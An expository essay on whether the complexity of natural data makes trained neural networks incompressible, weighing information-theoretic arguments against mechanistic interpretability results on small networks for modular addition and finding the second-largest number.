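# Whether the complexity of natural data forces trained models to be incompressible

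## The argument that a model must be as complicated as its world

A trained neural network is compressible to the degree that a description shorter than the network itself can reproduce what the network does. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text, and measures its errors with a single number, the loss. After each batch of examples, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers write the training program, but nobody writes the weights themselves, and a finished network may have billions of them.

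Researchers disagree about whether a trained network can have a short description. Some hold that the weights are a record of a complicated world, so any faithful description must be about as long as that record. Others answer that natural data have structure, which a much shorter description can capture. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but part of it comes from the word "incompressible", which covers several properties that need not occur together.

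### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the pessimists' case most clearly, for an audience of neuroscientists. They note that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and that students in an ordinary course learn to understand this code. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and run any experiment they like, but they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the numbers.

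The code did not contain the trained network's knowledge, so that knowledge must have come from the world through the training data. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or aluminium foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a person or a network has to learn and store them one at a time, and the same is true for thousands of other kinds of object. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from a world that is "complicated and (arguably) not compressible", and any description that works as well as the model must contain that information too. Since Lillicrap and Kording also hold that people can only understand compact things, they conclude that communicating a working model of something like image recognition is presumably hopeless,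 and that researchers should instead study the learning rule, the architecture and the loss, which do fit on a page.

They cite two estimates of how much a person knows. One is that people know roughly 30,000 object categories, with possibly megabytes of information about each. The other is that a person's knowledge of their own language takes up more than one megabyte. These estimates are very far apart. A megabyte of plain text is the length of a long novel, which a person can read, but 30,000 categories at a megabyte each come to 30 gigabytes, which is more than anyone could read.

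They illustrate compressibility with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules, applied in order of importance, make a player unbeatable. For Go, they know of no compact way to judge a position. They describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of instructional books have long tried to condense the game and have largely failed.

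They also point to the number of possible Go games, more than 10 to the power 10^48, and remark that knowledge which halves such a number is essentially useless. This is the weak part of the case, because the number of situations a rule must cover puts no lower limit on the rule's length. Schoolchildren learn one short procedure for addition that covers infinitely many sums, and tic-tac-toe has 85,000 games for every rule. The failure of the books is better evidence, though it shows only what human authors have managed. Go is also a poor match for the balloon example because its rules are short, so the weights of a Go network need not be filled with arbitrary facts from outside the game.

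One objection is that a brain or a network may have a middle level of description, as a gas does. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe it well enough to predict and control it. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth. In their view, a simplified account might still help with something like eye movements, where the world is simple, but it could not perform a task whose environment has no compact description. They hedge these claims and allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for trained networks. Their test for such a language is whether programmers could use it to write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training.

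Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had reached a similar view of the world from the history of AI a few months earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton observes that methods built on human insight into a problem have repeatedly lost to search and learning, which are general methods that scale with computing power. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because they belong to an "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. The history supports a narrower claim, that people who tried to write the contents down in advance did worse than machines that learned them. It does not show whether someone could write a short description afterwards by inspecting the trained machine.

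The same worry came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on the post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, where the writer Gwern offered the slogan "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." The post itself disputes the idea that older kinds of model are easy to read. A textbook causal diagram linking season, rain, sprinkler and wet pavement looks transparent, but if the words are replaced with random strings, the reader is lost even though the mathematics stays the same. On this account, the diagram was readable mostly because of its labels, and one with a billion unlabelled nodes would be as opaque as any neural network.

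Other participants in that discussion found this too strong. One pointed to a small, readable program that usefully recognises handwritten characters, and proposed the weaker claim that no readable model could be sufficient for artificial general intelligence. Another listed large symbolic models that no single person fully understands but that people can still read and repair, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan renderer and a simulator of epidemics. A later reviewer argued that size matters. If a causal model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the causal model is easier to understand, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, presumably neither is readable. The exchange consists of opinions and examples, with no measurements. The game engine is an awkward case for Lillicrap and Kording because it is long and people understand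 it piece by piece, although, unlike a trained model, it was written by people who named the pieces.

### Four meanings of "incompressible"

When someone calls a trained network incompressible, they may have any of these properties in mind:

| Property | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Large stored size | The weights take up many bits |
| No short code | No short program produces the same outputs |
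| No readable explanation | No description that a person can follow predicts the network's behaviour |
| No faster route | No procedure reaches the output in fewer steps than running the network |

A model's stored size is easy to measure but shows little about how much information the model contains. A file with the same weight copied a billion times is large, but one line can describe it. Lillicrap and Kording themselves report that other researchers had compressed networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from millions of weights to around 100,000 free parameters.

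Code length does not determine readability. A telephone directory has no short code, yet anyone can use it. Conversely, Lillicrap and Kording stress that nobody can read the 100,000-parameter image networks, or even the compressed versions of much smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits.

The length of a program doesn't determine how long it takes to run. The directory has a long description but gives an answer instantly. A program that scrambles a number with a cryptographic function a billion times fits in a few lines, but nobody knows a way to get its answer without performing all billion rounds. Stephen Wolfram is pessimistic about explaining neural networks because of this lack of shortcuts, which he calls computational irreducibility.

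The argument from balloons starts from the amount of information that training puts into the weights and ends with a claim about readable explanations. To connect them, it needs the absence of a short code and a further premise that Lillicrap and Kording state openly: "compactness is necessary for what we would call a meaningful understanding". The telephone directory already gives a reason to doubt that premise. The claim about code must also hold for approximate copies, because most researchers would be delighted with a short program that matched the network on all but a few odd inputs, and the proof that no perfect copy is that short would matter little to them. The argument does not consider running time.

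### What random data require of a model

The reply from structure begins by distinguishing data that are hard to predict from data that contain a great deal to learn, since "complicated" can mean either. Information theory has several measures of complexity, and the older ones do not separate these two properties.

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures unpredictability. If a source produces outcome x with probability P(x), the surprise of that outcome is log₂ 1/P(x) bits, and the entropy is the average surprise:

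H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

No code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source it encodes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy is a property of a source, so it isn't defined for a single fixed object such as one particular novel or one particular set of weights.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an individual string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, with no limit on how long the program runs. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Anyone with a network's training program, data and random starting numbers can repeat the training and recover the weights, so the complexity of the weights cannot exceed the combined length of those three by more than a small constant. Simple data therefore produce weights that are simple in this sense,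 however many weights there are.

A counting argument shows that most strings have no short program. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^101 programs of 100 bits or less, so nearly all of those strings have no program that short. The LessWrong text *most complex things are not very compressible* applies this to *Romeo and Juliet*, noting that the play compresses well compared with random characters but that it would be shocking if a Turing machine with only 100 states printed it word for word. That seems right, and it supports the pessimists up to a point. But the argument counts all possible strings, and the data used to train networks is not a uniform sample of them.

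Researchers can refute a claim that a large trained network is incompressible by finding a shorter description of it, but they cannot prove such a claim. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recall Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system of proof has a constant L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody will prove that a given network of several gigabytes cannot be produced by a program of, say, a hundred kilobytes.

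The measure that separates learnable content from noise builds on the two-part code, a description of data in two pieces. The first piece specifies a model H, and the second specifies the data with that model's help. The best two-part code minimises the sum:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H) ]

A more elaborate model earns its place only if it saves more bits in the second piece than it costs in the first. Finzi and colleagues add a limit on running time. Take all programs P that can assign probabilities to data, and generate samples, within a time bound T. Let P⋆ be the one that minimises

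|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. They then define two quantities:

S_T(X) = |P⋆| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P⋆(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the length of the best model. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a predictor with time bound T.

Three strings of a million bits each illustrate the difference. The first repeats 01 half a million times. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin. The third consists of 10,000 "words", each picked at random from a fixed list of 1,024 random 100-bit patterns. Suppose that a very short program takes about 100 bits, though the exact figure depends on the programming language.

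| String | Bits for the model | Bits for the data, given the model |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | about 100 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Words from a fixed list | about 102,500 | 100,000 |

The repeating string needs one instruction. The coin tosses also need only one, "every bit is equally likely", because there is nothing more to learn, and all million bits go into the second piece. Only the string made from the word list needs a long model. Storing the list takes 102,400 bits, but each word then takes 10 bits instead of 100, so the total falls from a million bits to about 202,500.

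Unpredictability in the data does not make a model complicated. Finzi and colleagues prove that uniformly random data, the most disordered possible, call for the simplest model. They extend this result to the output of cryptographic generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string. Such a string has low entropy and low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and the seed reproduce it. But a predictor with a realistic amount of time cannot distinguish it from coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal and its epiplexity is nearly constant. They also observe that in typical datasets the epiplexity is orders of magnitude smaller than the random part, and measured code lengths of language models support this.

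A model may not even need all the structure in its data. A network that labels photographs must predict the label from the picture, but it doesn't need to be able to draw the picture. For such cases, Finzi and colleagues define a conditional epiplexity, which counts only the program that maps the picture to the label.

The word list is the part of the balloon argument that holds up. Facts about balloons are arbitrary, but they recur, and a predictor saves bits by storing them if balloons appear often enough in the data. The world's complexity therefore forces a model to be long only if the world contains a very large number of recurring facts that no shorter rule generates. Human culture and language plausibly contain that many. Epiplexity also typically grows with the size of the dataset, since more data make rarer patterns worth storing. But a long list of such facts might be readable entry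 by entry, if someone could find the entries.

### The dispute over empirical data

Philosophers of science argued about whether the world is compressible before anyone asked this about networks. A traditional view treats scientific laws as compressions of observations. For example, Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions replace a long table of where the planets were each night. McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, rejected this view. Every raw measurement depends partly on perturbations that follow no pattern, such as friction, stray vibration and impurities in the sample. McAllister claimed that raw data sets are therefore algorithmically random and have no description shorter than themselves. Laws pick out patterns that the data show only with some noise.

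One of McAllister's examples is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The formula agreed with Balmer's measurements to within one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this impressive but says the formula does not compress the data, because it does not generate the exact figures.

Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005. They work with minimum message length, a method of inference that uses a two-part code. The first part encodes a curve through the data, and the second encodes each point's distance from the curve. The distances are small numbers, so they take fewer bits than the original measurements. They wrote that dozens if not hundreds of papers had compressed real data this way, in fields from psychiatry to wildfire prediction, and that each was a counterexample to McAllister's claim. *Compressibility and the Algorithmic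 Theory of Laws* (Wheeler, 2019) describes the exchange in detail.

McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, objected that the second piece still has one entry for every data point, so the description of an infinite data set remains infinite. Wheeler answers that nobody has shown that the universe contains infinite data, and that the idea of a law doesn't limit how much extra data may accompany it.

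Twardy, Gardner and Dowe have the better argument on the literal claim. Balmer's formula predicts each wavelength to one part in 40,000, which gives about the first 15 binary digits, so only the remaining digits need recording. With enough spectral lines, this saves more digits than it takes to write the formula, and the data are compressed. McAllister is right that the remainder stays long and patternless, but it belongs to the second part of the code. The model, in the first part, is one line of algebra. If raw data were entirely random, as McAllister maintained in 2003, the best model of them would be as short as the one for coin tosses. A network could still memorise the noise in its training examples, and its weights would then contain bits that a good model of the source does not need.

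McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, stresses that any data set can be split into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. For example, measurements of sea-surface height fit an ellipsoid about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. That pattern is very simple but leaves large discrepancies. Regional and local patterns, from currents, tides and wind, take longer to describe but fit the measurements more closely. McAllister's main conclusion, that every such pattern is equally real, is contentious. For compressibility, it matters more that each closer fit requires a longer description.

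### Length against error

The same trade governs explanations of a trained network. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the network as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as another function g, which should be simpler and close to f. Let κ_f(δ) be the length of the shortest program whose error against f is at most δ. Rao proves that

κ_f(0) = K(f)

An explanation with no error cannot be shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the network's behaviour, because an explanation that never differs from the network computes the same function and so has the same shortest program. A companion theorem states that any explanation substantially shorter than that program must differ from the network on at least one input.

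The theorem is correct, but it supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. The limit is K(f), whose size is left open and may be far smaller than the stored size of the weights. The guaranteed failure can be a single wrong output on one input, which for a language model might be gibberish that no user will ever type. Rao also counts any sufficiently short program as interpretable, so the result is about code length rather than readability.

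The argument then depends on how quickly κ_f(δ) falls as the permitted error δ grows. For smooth functions of d inputs, whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, Rao shows that a length of order (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) is enough, by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. This is only an upper bound, though Rao takes its exponential growth in d as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. Particular functions can have far shorter descriptions. For example, a one-line program can compute the average of a thousand inputs. Rao's lower bound for the same class of functions, when solved for the length, grows only in proportion to d.

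The worst case is a function with no structure, such as a table that assigns a random 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n possible inputs of n bits. An exact description takes about 2^n bits. Rao states that every explanation even slightly shorter than this must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, but the proof, which counts candidate programs, shows this only for programs of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits. Standard results on lossy compression put the true threshold at about 0.19 × 2^n bits. So even for pure noise, a reader who accepts errors on a quarter of the inputs can have a description less than a fifth as long as the exact one. That description is still enormous, and an explanation that gets a quarter of yes-or-no questions wrong is a poor one.

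Lillicrap and Kording's remark about heavy tails is a claim about this curve. The error reaches zero after three rules in tic-tac-toe, but they expect it to fall slowly in Go, and by extension in vision and language, so that any description of manageable length would leave out much of the skill. They gave no measured curve for any of these.

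## Small networks trained on modular addition and on finding the second-largest number

The balloon argument depends on a world full of arbitrary facts. A formal task has none, because a short exact rule determines every correct answer. If the world were the only source of complexity in a trained network, a network trained on a formal task should have a short description that people can read. Researchers have checked this on networks small enough to study weight by weight. They found such a description for modular addition, but for finding the second-largest number, which is just as easy to state, they have found one only for the smallest networks.

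### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 wraps around like a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify, so a full answer table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule that generates the table fits on one line: add the two numbers and, if the result is 113 or more, subtract 113.

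Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task. Its single layer has an attention step that gathers information from the two input numbers and passes it to 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (an operation called ReLU). The dimensions they report imply about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times the size of the answer table.

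The network trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800. At first it only memorised these and failed on all the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs began to rise, and it reached nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It places numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The computation has four steps:

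1. The first weights convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which are the positions of two points on a circle.
2. The attention step and the neurons combine these into the position for the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of subtracting 113.
3. The last weights give each candidate answer c a score, cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
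4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and answers with the c that has the highest total.

The score in step 3 is exactly 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer, but with a single frequency the closest wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 falls 14 × 8 = 112 steps round the circle, one step short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

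The best evidence for this account comes from replacing parts of the network with the formula. When Nanda and colleagues substituted a weighted sum of the five cosines for the network's own scores, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only the five lowered it by 70%. So a program with five frequencies, five coefficients and a few lines of code predicts the answers better than the 227,000 weights it describes. The fit is looser inside the network, where a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512 neurons.

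This outcome depended on the training method as well as the data. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes and built the circular method over the next 8,000, and only then did weight decay remove the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure only memorised. They were trained on the same pairs, generated by the same rule, but stored a table of some 3,800 answers, which takes about 26,000 bits to write out.

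*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that other training choices also change the circuit a network learns for modular addition. One-layer transformers use a handful of frequencies, whereas simpler networks without attention use a number equal to about half the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113.

### Turning an explanation into a shorter check

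Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons produce the right sines and cosines in step 2, but not how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related network, which adds modulo 59 and whose attention step simply averages the two inputs. Averaging two points on a circle gives a point at the half-way angle, w(a+b)/2, so the neurons have to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly at its own offset φ, that the offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and that each neuron's output weights have almost exactly twice its input offset. Summing over many such neurons approximates an integral:

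∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score from step 3. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, so one sentence about rectangles replaces a list of several hundred neurons.

Earlier researchers had named the method these averaging networks use the "pizza" algorithm, to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. In the pizza algorithm, every score is multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs and makes the answer unreliable there. The clock formula lacks this factor, yet it fitted the pizza network's scores better, explaining 98% of their variation, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker signals at twice the main frequency, which correct the scores where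 the main method fails. A formula can evidently fit a network's outputs closely and still describe the wrong mechanism.

To test their account, Yip and colleagues used it to bound the error of the neuron layer without running every pair of inputs. The bound was 48% to 70% of the true integral, while the error they measured directly was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation is at least partly right, but this one is more than ten times the measured error. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel. The account also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron.

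Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same idea to the accuracy of a whole network. Their task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their networks had one attention step and no neurons. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies whichever number has the most weight. A proof, in this setting, is a calculation on the weights whose result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation. These are averages over 151 networks:

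| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible lists | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Run a reduced set of cases that covers the rest | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The first use of the explanation cut the work of the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further weakened the guarantee much more, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues attribute this to what they call structureless noise. Subtracting the readable pattern from each table of weights leaves small residues with no visible order. In practice these mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, and the worst cases multiply from one table to the next. The task itself contains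 no noise, so the residues must come from training, which starts from random weights and stops before it has removed every trace of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, funded this work and concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a looser standard, the heuristic explanation, which is a best guess made by assuming that the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same largest-of-four network came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

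### Forty bits for ten weights

A standard that gives up proof needs some other way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC's measure is surprise accounting, which resembles the two-part code:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, adding one bit for each yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone the other way. The second term measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is, given the explanation.

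ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, or 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate adds 1 bit but reduces each case to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. The total drops to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 checks on the gates and leaves nothing to explain, so the total is 23 bits.

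ARC counts a trained network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of optimisation used to train it, which is roughly the number of times training had to halve the space of possible weights to reach the final ones. Under this standard, a lookup table counts as a good explanation of a network that has memorised a list of arbitrary facts, if no shorter explanation exists.

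ARC's *AlgZoo*, which appeared in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

The smallest of them reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After it has read both numbers, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the output weights convert these values into the answer "first position", where the 3 stands.

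The trained network does nearly the same. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. If a₀ and a₁ were equal everywhere, the network would never err. In four of the wedges, equality is unnecessary as long as the larger coefficient is the right one. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two wedges, so any mismatch there causes mistakes close to the line, and there training has made the two coefficients equal to about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. ARC's bill for this explanation is as follows:

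| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four of them is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Equality to one part in 2^11 in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

This leaves almost no surprise. The near-equality implies an error rate of one in 2π × 2^11, or about one in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network, and so regards the network as fully understood. Stored at 32 bits per weight, the network takes 320 bits, eight times as many. More than half of the 40 bits are used for numerical precision, and only 18 describe the plan of the computation.

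This method does not scale, because it goes through the wedges one by one and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. For a much longer computation, the checks would take more bits than the weights.

### The network with 432 weights

The next network in the series takes three numbers as input and has four neurons, 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of regions it had to check. Estimating the network's accuracy this way is about as efficient as running it on random lists. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, though it is less sure than with the first. The analysis again led to a better hand-built network, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

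The third network takes ten numbers as input, has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and is 95.3% accurate. Its weights fit in less than two kilobytes. Despite substantial effort, ARC could not fully explain the network.

ARC did work out what five of the neurons compute. One holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, if it does. The other three each compare the latest number with a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one particular recent entry. Such maxima are useful because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network it can explain, using 22 neurons to compute all ten of these maxima, and it is 99% accurate. By the same count as before, a network of that size has 726 weights, which makes it larger than the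 trained network that ARC could not fully explain.

The other eleven neurons are mostly connected to many others, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. Errors from the approximations also add up, and ARC had no way to account for the total. It therefore could not calculate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random lists, and it set this as an open challenge.

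Readers on LessWrong took up the challenge. One modelled four of the neurons as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This accounted for 99% of the variation in those four, but the reader had not studied most of the other neurons. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that when the largest number comes before the second-largest, the number of steps between them determines which of a group of comparing neurons switch off. Once that pattern is fixed, the rest of the computation is linear algebra, with a separate case for each pair of positions. The network also got every list right when Keane set all but the two largest numbers to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Keane was unsure whether this work met the terms of the challenge, and neither reader derived the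 network's accuracy from the weights alone.

ARC has since made progress on a related problem. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to calculate the average output of a network with random, untrained weights without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the precision of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It does not yet work for trained networks because it does not track the particular dependencies between neurons that matter in them. Random weights, like the coin tosses in the earlier comparison of strings, need only a simple statistical model. The 432 weights are harder to handle because training has partly organised them, in a way that nobody has fully worked out.

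The second-largest-number network shows the trade between length and error that Rao described. "Give the position of the second-largest number" describes the network in one line, but it is wrong for 4.7% of lists. A more accurate description would have to account for which lists the network gets wrong, and the only known description that does this is the list of its 432 weights. The addition network doesn't have this problem, because it makes practically no mistakes and its one-line rule covers nearly everything it does.

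### The bias towards simple functions

These networks all came close to the simple rule behind their data, although they could have fitted their training examples in many other ways. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) investigated why, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits specifies each function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so they estimated each function's complexity with a standard compression method that looks for repeated patterns in its string.

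In the first experiment, a network was given random weights 100 million times. It computed individual simple functions far more often than individual complex ones, with a function's probability falling roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. Since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, the two effects nearly cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity.

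Next they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For any set of training answers, 2^64 functions fit perfectly, so a learner with no bias toward any of them does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The networks predicted the test answers well when the target function was simple but poorly when it was very complex, even though they still fitted all 64 training answers. Ard Louis, one of the researchers, notes in a summary for the University of Oxford that most functions are complex, and that networks do no better than guessing on average across all functions.

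The pessimists' argument holds when the targets are complex. A network that has fitted answers without a pattern is incompressible because of its data. But such a network is useless for prediction, and networks predict natural data well, which is evidence that natural data are not patternless.

Mingard and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the network. With one type of neuron, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. These networks still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function, but they made many more errors than ordinary networks on simple targets. They tended to learn functions more complex than the target, whereas ordinary networks tended to learn simpler ones. Networks with larger starting weights also made more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs. The ordinary networks'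 advantage shrank when Mingard and colleagues gave some of the digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex.

These experiments measure the complexity of a network's list of answers, not the readability of its weights. A network can compute a simple function in a complicated way, as the one with 432 weights appears to do, so simple data do not guarantee a readable network. Some of the disorder in a trained network comes from the training itself: the random starting weights, memorised answers that were never removed, and neurons that take part in several computations at once.

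### Whether the standard or the effort is at fault

One reply is that ARC asks for too much. An explanation passes its test only if someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* defends this goal as more concrete than its earlier ones and closer to useful applications, but most people who want to understand a machine don't want to do this. ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. Someone who knows that the network looks for the second-largest number and is right 95% of the time already understands a good deal by an everyday standard.

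The reply has some merit, but current understanding of the 432-weight network would fall short of a gentler standard too. ARC also tried the usual approach of working out what each neuron does, and explained five of the sixteen. Later readers learned more about the remaining neurons but still reported large gaps. Knowing the task also doesn't help explain the 4.7% of lists on which the network fails, and people who study a network for safety mostly want to know when it will fail.

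The other reply is that researchers have not tried hard enough or have used the wrong tools. The best example is multiplication modulo a prime number. Networks learn this task as reliably as addition, but their weights looked like a dense mixture of all frequencies, which researchers took as a sign of a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong kind of frequency. Every prime has a number whose powers produce all the non-zero numbers modulo that prime. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the dense mixture reduces to a few frequencies and shows that the network is adding exponents.

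The evidence from automated conversion is more mixed. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that converts small recurrent networks into Python code without human help. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4, then a leading language model, could not write a correct program. The networks for the other 30 tasks may still be expressible as short code that a better converter could find.

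In some cases, though, a network may not have learned the rule behind its training labels. In a public challenge, people tried to recover the hidden function used to label a small transformer's training data. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out how the network assigns its labels but did not recover the function, which they argue the network never learned. If they are right, further analysis would have described the network in more detail without revealing the function.

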